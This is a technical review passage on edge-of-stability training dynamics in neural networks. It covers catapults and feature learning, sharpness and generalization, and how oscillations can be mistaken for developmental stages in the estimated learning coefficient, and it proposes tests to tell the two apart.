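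The result is weaker for the full network, because the proof that small steps never lower the bias appreciably covers only the mean model. That model leaves out the signal, which could keep lowering the bias slowly after A reaches zero and could also make the posterior favour negative biases as data accumulate. The experiment stopped every run at the same training time, so it shows at least a change in timing.

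Ahn and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger networks. One had 2,000 hidden units and also had to learn which directions in the input carried the signal. Its bias fell further with a larger step size, while the average output weight oscillated. In a ResNet-18 trained with the full batch on two classes of CIFAR-10, larger steps lowered the median bias of the last convolutional layer. The same effect appeared in minibatch training on all ten classes. These experiments make it less likely that the effect is specific to the three-parameter network, but they do not show whether small steps would eventually produce the same biases.

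### Which training examples benefit

The edge of stability can also affect some training examples differently from others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this by splitting a training run in two. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, one branch continued unchanged. The other continued with half the step size, which doubled the threshold to 400 and made training stable again. The branches were identical until then, so any later difference comes from the change in step size.

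They followed four groups of 50 training examples and compared the branches at equal training time. The alignment in the table is the share of a group's squared gradient that lies along the direction of greatest curvature, measured shortly after training reaches the edge of stability.

| Group | Examples | Alignment | Loss falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-outliers | Correct labels, images shifted far away from the other class | 0.68 | At the edge |
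| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | At the edge |
| Boundary points | Images whose nearest neighbours come from both classes | 0.09 | After leaving the edge |
| Inliers | Images close to the average of their class | 0.02 | After leaving the edge |

Self-stabilization explains why the effect differs between groups. On the average path at the edge, training follows −∇L and an additional term, −(α/β)∇S, which keeps the sharpness S from rising. For a group with loss ℓ, this term lowers the loss at the rate

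(α/β)·(∇ℓ·∇S)

A group therefore benefits if the changes that reduce sharpness also reduce its own loss. For the training set as a whole, ∇L·∇S equals −α, which is negative whenever the network would otherwise sharpen. At equal training time, staying at the edge thus raises the average loss, even though it helps the outliers. (The branch with the smaller step size needs twice as many steps to cover that time.)

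Kwag and colleagues also calculated ∇ℓ·∇S directly, to check that alignment with the sharpest direction is a fair substitute for it. After adjusting for gradient size, the two measures ranked the groups similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The same group ranked first on both measures at 77% of checkpoints, compared with 25% by chance.

Two further experiments support this explanation. The first shifted each input-outlier by the same distance but in its own random direction, so that the examples no longer pulled the network the same way. The group's alignment collapsed and its advantage largely disappeared, which shows that being unusual is not enough for an example to benefit. The second used cross-entropy loss, whose gradients vanish once the network classifies an example confidently. The input-outliers were still aligned but had almost no gradient, and only the mislabelled examples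 benefited. These results fit Rosenfeld and Risteski's finding that a few outlying examples with opposing signals can dominate the sharpest direction.

Since the shifted images are artificial, Kwag and colleagues also looked at unmodified images. Before training reached the edge of stability, an image's distance from its class average had almost no relation to its alignment (rank correlation −0.11). At the edge, the correlation rose to a moderate 0.39, and later it turned negative.

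The differences in loss appear as curves, without a typical size. The effect clearly has limits. On small ImageNet images, input-outliers benefited from training at the edge of stability when there were two or three classes. With five or ten classes, every group did better after training left the edge, probably because several directions of high curvature compete when there are more classes. With two classes, the trade-off also appeared in a convolutional network, a ResNet and minibatch training, though the group that benefited most varied.

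Most of this evidence suggests that the instability changes the timing of learning. In the branch with the smaller step size, the input-outliers stayed strongly aligned until the sharpness reached 400 and training was at the edge again. When Kwag and colleagues split the run well after training had reached the edge, the branches ended with similar results. But because the control branch also returns to the edge, we can't tell from this comparison what a permanently stable run would learn.

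A small two-dimensional experiment helps distinguish learning a feature from the instability that follows. Kwag and colleagues shifted eight of 208 training points in the same direction and trained a network with 50 hidden units. Two units specialized in the shifted points, and the network had fitted them before the sharpness first crossed the threshold. During the oscillations that followed, the loss on the shifted points varied over three orders of magnitude, while the loss on the other points varied by a factor of about two. Someone who tracked only the shifted points could mistake these oscillations for the moment the network learned them.

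Some evidence suggests that the network's function changes lastingly. With images of cats and dogs instead of cars and trucks, the boundary points dominated the sharpest direction, and the branch that stayed at the edge of stability was more accurate on boundary images that the researchers had altered to cause errors. When they moved the input-outliers farther away, so that the outliers dominated that direction instead, the other branch was more accurate. Both results come from a single random seed, so they are only suggestive.

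### Catapults and feature learning

Zhu and colleagues traced spikes in the training loss to the leading kernel directions. The spikes are temporary, but the researchers argue that catapults also change which features of the input the network uses.

They measure this with the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For each example, they take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and multiply it by its own transpose, then average these matrices over the examples. The average shows which directions in the input affect the output most. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the network's AGOP and that of the true function, so it equals 1 when the two are proportional.

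Suppose the true function is x₁x₂ and the inputs are 50 independent standard normal numbers, so only the first two inputs matter. A network equally sensitive to all 50, with no correlation between its sensitivities, would have an alignment of 0.2. As it learns to ignore the 48 irrelevant inputs, its alignment rises towards 1.

On a synthetic dataset, smaller batches gave more catapults, higher alignment and lower test loss:

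| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The step size in these runs was half the initial threshold for the whole dataset. Full-batch training therefore started in the stable range, but small batches with unusually high curvature could still cause overshooting. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on image datasets, using a state-of-the-art model in place of the unknown true function.

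As a control, they repeated the comparison with a step size 20 times smaller, at which they expected no catapults. Batch size then had little effect on test performance. This fits their explanation, but smaller steps also weaken the effect of minibatch noise, so the control cannot show whether catapults or noise caused the original difference. Their count of catapults has a similar problem, because it includes every step at which η exceeds the batch's threshold, and small batches allow more steps in each pass through the data.

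In the full-batch experiments, which have no minibatch noise, Zhu and colleagues set off several catapults by repeatedly raising the step size. Alignment rose and test error fell as the catapults accumulated. But each larger step also takes training further, so a convincing control would need to train with small steps until the network's function stopped changing.

For very wide networks, theory suggests that a control trained below the threshold would never catch up. In this lazy regime, a wide network keeps an almost fixed kernel and can fit the training data without learning new features, so more training after it converges would not help. If a catapult moves the network out of this regime and improves its features, it changes the solution the network reaches. In narrower networks, or under scalings that allow features to change at small step sizes, a catapult may only change when the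 network learns those features.

The benefit of catapults also depends on the task. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, catapults helped when the target function depended on only a few input directions. When the target depended on all of them, catapults improved neither alignment nor test performance. A network with a fixed kernel can already learn such a target well, so learning new features helps less.

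They also compared seven optimizers, including Adam, and found that higher alignment correlated with better test performance. This supports using alignment as a measure of useful features, but it does not show that catapults caused the differences between optimizers.

### Flatness and generalization

When large steps help, a common explanation is that they lead to flatter minima. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data, and a small shift of the surface should raise the loss only slightly at a flat minimum. If this argument were generally right, almost every catapult would improve the network. But Cohen and colleagues say they are not claiming any connection between sharpness and generalization, and that they do not know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

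One objection is that rescaling the weights changes the sharpness but not the function. For example, the loss (uv − 1)²/2 has sharpness 2 at u = v = 1 and 4.25 at u = 2, v = ½, although uv = 1 at both. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by allowing each weight to change in proportion to its size. From either solution, increasing both weights by 10 per cent raises the product to 1.21 and the loss to 0.022.

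*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. It compared models trained on the same data with the same architecture, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper model of every pair has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlation was close to zero or negative. The models differed in their regularization and data augmentation, so this was not a direct test of instability, but it does show that lower sharpness does not reliably indicate a better network.

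Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose experiments included fine-tuned image and language models, found that sharpness was related more closely to training settings such as the step size than to generalization. Larger steps went with better generalization in some experiments and worse in others. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike the training set. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization on small image datasets, but it did not carry over to these larger models.

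The mean model shows how flatness and generalization can occur together without flatness being the cause. A more negative bias lowers the curvature, and in the full network it also filters out noise. In the catapult model, smaller weights lower the curvature but leave the function unchanged. Whether generalization improves therefore depends on what changes in the network when the curvature falls.

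In a related explanation, Kwag and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the effect of limiting sharpness depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. They also cite Tongtong Liang and colleagues, who found that stable minima of two-layer ReLU networks can generalize poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. At these minima, units that are rarely active but have large weights fit small groups of training examples. Each of these units affects so few examples that it adds little to the average curvature, so a network can memorize part of its data while staying below the stability threshold.

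## How an instability is mistaken for a stage, and how to tell them apart

When a network acquires a new skill, its loss falls, its performance on particular inputs improves, and some of its parts take on new roles. To find these developmental stages without knowing beforehand what the network will learn, researchers need a measurement that works for any task. The estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, is one candidate, but it also changes when overly large steps make the network swing back and forth across a valley in the loss.

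### Stage boundaries from the estimated learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ̂ through the training of two small transformers. One is a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The other has about 52,000 parameters and predicts the value of an unknown linear function for a new input, after seeing a few examples of the function.

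To divide training into stages, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the estimates of λ and compute its slope against the logarithm of the number of steps. They place a boundary at each checkpoint where the slope is zero, or where it comes close enough to zero without crossing it. The rule is based on Bayesian phase transitions. Between transitions, the posterior stays around one solution and λ should stop changing. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of logarithmic time. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

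It divides the language model's training into five stages:

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | The network learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It starts using word position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
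| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Two second-layer heads complete an induction circuit |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The evidence in the last column doesn't depend on λ̂. Near the end of LM1, the network's predictions come closest to those of a simple table of token pairs. Until then, deleting the position information barely changes the loss, but afterwards deleting it increases the loss. The attention heads in LM3 and LM4, which carry information from one place in the text to another, together form an induction circuit. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. As it forms, the network gets better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

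The regression model also has five stages. In LR1 (up to step 1,000), it learns to predict zero regardless of the examples, and in LR2 (up to step 40,000), it learns to use them. λ̂ falls by 12.3 in LR3 (up to step 126,000) and by 44.1 in LR4 (up to step 320,000). During these two stages, many weights in the normalization layers shrink to zero, and the model gets worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5.

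When the analysis was repeated with five random seeds for each model, LM1 to LM4 and all five regression stages appeared every time, although LM5 split into further stages in three of the runs. The stages are therefore not accidents of a single run. But the seeds changed only the initial weights and the batch order. The step size and data source, which largely determine when training becomes unstable, stayed the same, so an instability could also recur in all five runs.

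Hoogland and colleagues also compared λ̂ with the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, but only for the regression model. These curvature measures rose with λ̂ early in LR2, began to fall around step 20,000 while λ̂ was still rising, and turned upward again around step 120,000. Only one of the four stage boundaries was visible in them.

The lack of a mark on the sharpness is mild evidence against instability, since a large catapult should leave one. The evidence is weak because training used Adam, whose stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness rather than the ordinary one. The step size also changed throughout, rising to 0.003 by step 250,000 and then falling, whereas the language model used Adam with weight decay and a constant step size of 0.001.

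### What the estimator registers in a valley

Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates of λ even away from minima, where it is not defined, by pulling the samples strongly towards the checkpoint. They leave open why this works.

A calculation for a quadratic valley shows what can go wrong. It is a derivation from the estimator's definition, not a published result, and it agrees with a more general formula in Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. The estimate is

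λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples. A second setting, γ, is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. Take one direction with curvature a, and let the checkpoint lie a distance x from the valley floor. If the sampler works perfectly, this direction contributes

½·nβa/(nβa + γ) − ½·nβa·x²·(1 − (γ/(nβa + γ))²)

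The first term depends only on the curvature. It grows towards ½ and then levels off, as the values below show. The first column uses the standard β = 1/log n with 5,000 examples, and the second uses the settings for the two-layer language model.

| Curvature a | nβ = 587, γ = 100 | nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.492 | 0.342 |
| 50 | 0.498 | 0.458 |
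| 100 | 0.499 | 0.478 |

When the sharpness doubles from 50 to 100, λ̂ rises by 0.001 with the first settings and by 0.02 with the second. Progressive sharpening in the top direction and the plateau that follows it at the stability threshold therefore barely show in λ̂. The sampler's finite steps enlarge the effect somewhat. With the language model's settings, a direction of curvature 100 would contribute about 1.1 to λ̂ instead of 0.48, and the sampler would diverge above a curvature of about 180.

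Directions of moderate curvature affect λ̂ more. With the second settings, if the curvature in 100 directions rose from 1 to 2, λ̂ would rise by 6.2 even though the true λ stayed the same. Sharpening spread over many directions could therefore be mistaken for growing complexity.

The second term matters when the network oscillates. In a steep direction it is close to −½nβax², or minus nβ times the loss that the displacement adds. At the stability threshold, where a = 2/η, it becomes

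−nβx²/η

Suppose a network trains at η = 0.01 on 5,000 examples and swings 0.01 to either side of the valley floor. The swing raises the loss by only 0.01 but lowers λ̂ by 5.9. Averaging estimates from both sides doesn't correct this, because x² is the same on both. If the swings grow and then die out, λ̂ dips and recovers even though the valley has not changed. The boundary rule would then mark a false stage of falling complexity.

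Logarithmic time makes such false stages more likely early in training. A 580-step cycle covers 0.46 units of log time if it begins at step 1,000, but only 0.03 if it begins at step 20,000, where smoothing would probably hide it.

Cutting the step size after a long period of oscillation makes the swings die out, so the loss drops and λ̂ rises. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* predicts the same combination for phase transitions and calls it "opposing staircases". In its experiment, an agent on a grid first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, and finally went straight to its goal. These changes in behaviour support interpreting the transitions as stages, but a drop in loss with a rise in λ̂ would not be enough by itself.

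### Where the published changes in λ̂ come from

Because λ̂ is a difference between two losses, the change in the samples' average loss over a stage equals the change in λ̂ divided by nβ, plus the change in the checkpoint's loss. The following values are calculated this way from the published numbers, with nβ = 21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model.

| Stage | Change in the checkpoint's loss | Implied change in the samples' loss |
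|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The numbers are approximate, since the published losses come from test data and the samples' losses from other data. But in LM4, LR1 and LR2 the samples' loss hardly changed, so nearly all of the rise in λ̂ came from the falling loss at the checkpoint. In these stages λ̂ adds little evidence beyond the loss curve. Either a new circuit that small random changes destroy or oscillations that die out would produce this pattern. For LM4, the attention heads are strong evidence of a new circuit. In LR2 the model clearly improved at using the examples, which is hard to explain by a change in oscillation alone.

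LM3 looks more suspicious, because λ̂ fell and a bump in the loss followed. In a one-layer language model, λ̂ also fell before a bump in the loss, between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the one-layer case closely, and they suggest that the fall in LM3 may have to do with interactions between heads. Oscillation could explain LM3's fall of 1.57 only if the swings added about 0.07 to the loss by the end of the stage. But a displacement raises the loss and lowers λ̂ at the same moment, so the fall in λ̂ should coincide with the bump. The fall came first, which counts against oscillation, although smoothing could have shifted the timing slightly.

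Oscillation is an even less likely explanation for LR3 and LR4. The swings would have to add 0.18 to the loss in LR3 and another 0.66 in LR4, but the measured loss fell in both. The shrinking normalization weights are a better explanation. When a normalization weight is zero, some of the weights that follow it no longer affect the output, and the loss surface becomes more degenerate.

The step size could still play a role. Hoogland and colleagues note that the free energy formula favours lower λ at equal loss, but that an ideal Bayesian learner would not be expected to adopt the more complex solution first. They suggest that the transition may come from a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient-based training. Large steps are one such difference, and they can have lasting effects on what a network learns, so these two stages would be worth rerunning with smaller steps.

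LR5 has the weakest support. λ̂ rises by only 3.56, while estimates made with different sampler seeds typically differ by 4.2. The same seed was used at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. The step size was also falling throughout LR5, which by itself tends to lower the loss and raise λ̂. If the falling step size caused the entire drop in loss, it would account for a rise of 1.9 in λ̂, about half the measured rise.

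### Two checks on the estimate

Cai provides evidence that displacement from a minimum can dominate λ̂ in practice. He trained five small fully connected networks on MNIST digits and estimated λ̂ at each epoch (one pass through the data). The average estimate was −3,161 after the first epoch, became positive after the eighth, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. A learning coefficient can't be negative. On a straight slope with gradient g, Cai's formula gives

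λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

because the samples slide downhill to a lower loss than the checkpoint's. As the slope flattens during training, λ̂ rises even if the degeneracy stays the same.

An alternative estimator multiplies the variance of the samples' losses by (nβ)² and doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint. In the same networks, it fell from 1,385 at epoch 1 to 180 at epoch 40, then rose to 228 at epoch 100. The two estimators agree only under ideal conditions, and here they moved in opposite directions for the first 40 epochs. All five networks had the same design, so other networks may behave differently.

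The variance estimator could help detect a false dip. In the example with a swing of 0.01, the displacement changes the variance estimate by less than 0.00001 and the usual estimate by −5.9. A dip that appears only in the usual estimate would therefore suggest oscillation. However, slopes in flat directions and noise from evaluating the loss on small batches raise the variance. Cai evaluates each sample on several batches to estimate this noise, then subtracts it. Without this correction, noise made up 77.5% of the variance at epoch 40 and hid the later rise.

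Another check follows from the formula for the valley and needs only the usual estimator. It involves rerunning the estimator with nβ and γ both multiplied by the same factor, say 2, and the sampler's step size divided by that factor to keep the sampler stable. With a factor of 2, the curvature term stays the same but the displacement term doubles, so a dip that doubles in depth comes from displacement and one that keeps its depth comes from curvature. This is exact only for a quadratic loss, so it is better to try several factors.

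### Tests on a single run

The other tests below use the training path directly. They are based on the mechanisms of instability and on simple examples. Except for the experiments named, they are proposals rather than established procedures.

| Test | Expected if the plateau is an oscillation | Expected if training is slowly leaving a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sharpness with the stability threshold | At or above the threshold before the event | No particular relation |
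| Follow successive steps along the sharpest direction | They alternate in sign | They keep the same sign |
| Measure the full-batch gradient on the plateau | Large | Small |
| Average two successive sets of weights | Loss falls sharply | Loss hardly changes |
| Restart with a smaller step size | Loss drops within a few steps | The plateau lasts for more steps |
| Change η and compare runs in training time | The event moves | The event stays in place |
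| Change the data at fixed η | The event remains if the network sharpens as before | The event moves or disappears with the data it depends on |

Comparing the sharpness with the threshold is most useful for ruling out an instability. If the sharpness stayed far below the threshold, the steps were too small to overshoot. A sharpness near the threshold is much weaker evidence that an instability caused the event, because a network can stay at the edge of stability for thousands of steps and learn something new in the meantime. The measurements have to start well before the event, because the swings need time to grow.

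It is easy to choose the wrong stability threshold. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the threshold is about 38,000 and applies to preconditioned sharpness. Someone who used 2/η instead would get 2,000 and could classify a stable run as unstable. Training with small batches has a different limit, which depends on batch sharpness.

Checking whether the steps alternate requires the weights from consecutive steps. Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps, so a two-step oscillation would be on the same side of the valley at every checkpoint, and the alternation would not be visible. The weights from three consecutive steps are enough to calculate the factor by which the movement along the sharpest direction changes from one step to the next, which is about −1 near the threshold.

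Steps also alternate in stable directions where η times the curvature is between 1 and 2, and minibatch noise can keep these swings going indefinitely, so alternation alone does not prove instability. A few full-batch steps from the same checkpoint would distinguish the two cases. If each step multiplies the displacement by −0.5, the swing shrinks to about a thousandth of its size in ten steps, whereas an unstable swing grows or persists. If several directions are unstable, the test has to track all of them, because the sharpest one may change from step to step.

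The size of the gradient limits how much of a plateau's height oscillation can explain. On a quadratic loss, a gradient G along a direction of curvature a corresponds to an added loss of G²/(2a). In an unstable direction a is at least 2/η, so the swings add at most

ηG²/4

In a quadratic approximation, swings along a direction with curvature of at least 2/η add at most η‖g‖²/4 to the loss, where η is the step size and g is the gradient. With η = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, that is 0.000025. If the loss later drops by 0.1, the swings dying down can't explain the drop. This test requires the full-batch gradient, because minibatch noise can make the gradient look large even at a saddle. A large full-batch gradient is less informative, because a network that is descending normally also has one.

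Averaging the weights takes the least compute of these tests. In the two-weight example with lasting cycles at η = 1.05, the loss alternates between 0.028 and 0.018, but halfway between the two points it is only 0.0006. Near the saddle of the same loss function, averaging leaves the loss at 0.5. A drop in loss after averaging shows that the weights are bouncing across a valley, but minibatch noise can also make them bounce in stable training. One can also compute λ̂ at the averaged weights, where most of the displacement term should vanish.

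### Tests that need a second run

Restarting from a saved checkpoint with a smaller step size directly tests what is causing the plateau. If oscillations are keeping the loss high, the loss falls almost at once. If the network is near a saddle, it needs about ten times as many steps to leave when the step size is a tenth as large. With Adam or momentum, the restart must also restore the optimizer's running averages, because resetting them may itself disturb training.

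Smaller steps also reduce minibatch noise, so an immediate drop in the loss does not prove instability. Another restart with larger batches and the original step size can serve as a control. If the loss falls in that run too, the cause is probably noise or an instability that only small batches produce. If it falls only with smaller steps, a full-batch instability is more likely.

A restart can test whether an instability caused an event, rather than what sustains a plateau, only if it begins before the sharpness reaches the threshold and the runs are compared at equal training time.

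For the language model at η = 0.001, the stage boundaries come at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. If the stages depend only on training time, halving the step size should move them to 1,800, 13,000, 17,000 and 34,000. An instability should move further. If the preconditioned sharpness starts near zero and rises in proportion to training time, an instability at step 6,500 would move to about step 26,000.

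The step-size comparison has two weaknesses. First, once the sharpness reaches the threshold, training follows a different path from gradient flow, so even a genuine stage that comes later may shift in training time. Second, the language model passed through its data only once. At half the step size, it would need twice as many examples to cover the same training time, or have to repeat some, so the runs would differ in data as well as step size. Halving the batch size would keep the number of examples equal but increase the gradient noise.

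Changing the data at a fixed step size tests whether an event depends on the structure of the data. If text contained no repeated sequences, for example, an induction circuit would be useless, so LM4 should disappear, while an instability unrelated to the circuit should remain. But an event that disappears when the dataset shrinks may still be an instability, since networks tend to sharpen less on less data.

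More precise interventions can reduce this ambiguity. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of plants and animals. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. Retraining without the dog showed that its effect on other items changed over time. Including the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once the network had to tell mammals from birds.

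In a further experiment, the researchers removed examples only during short periods. The loss changed most when they removed an example during the period when their theory predicted it would have the most influence. This result links a stage to particular examples at a particular time.

Removing a few typical examples should affect an instability less than a stage. But in experiments by Kwag and colleagues, a small group of unusual images was strongly aligned with the sharpest direction. Removing such a group could prevent an instability, which would look like evidence for a stage. Measuring the sharpness in the runs with and without the group would help tell them apart. If the sharpness differs, the step size in the second run can be adjusted so that η times the sharpness follows the same course as in the first. If the event is still absent, the network probably needed those examples to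 learn something. If it returns, the examples mattered mainly because they made the loss surface sharper.
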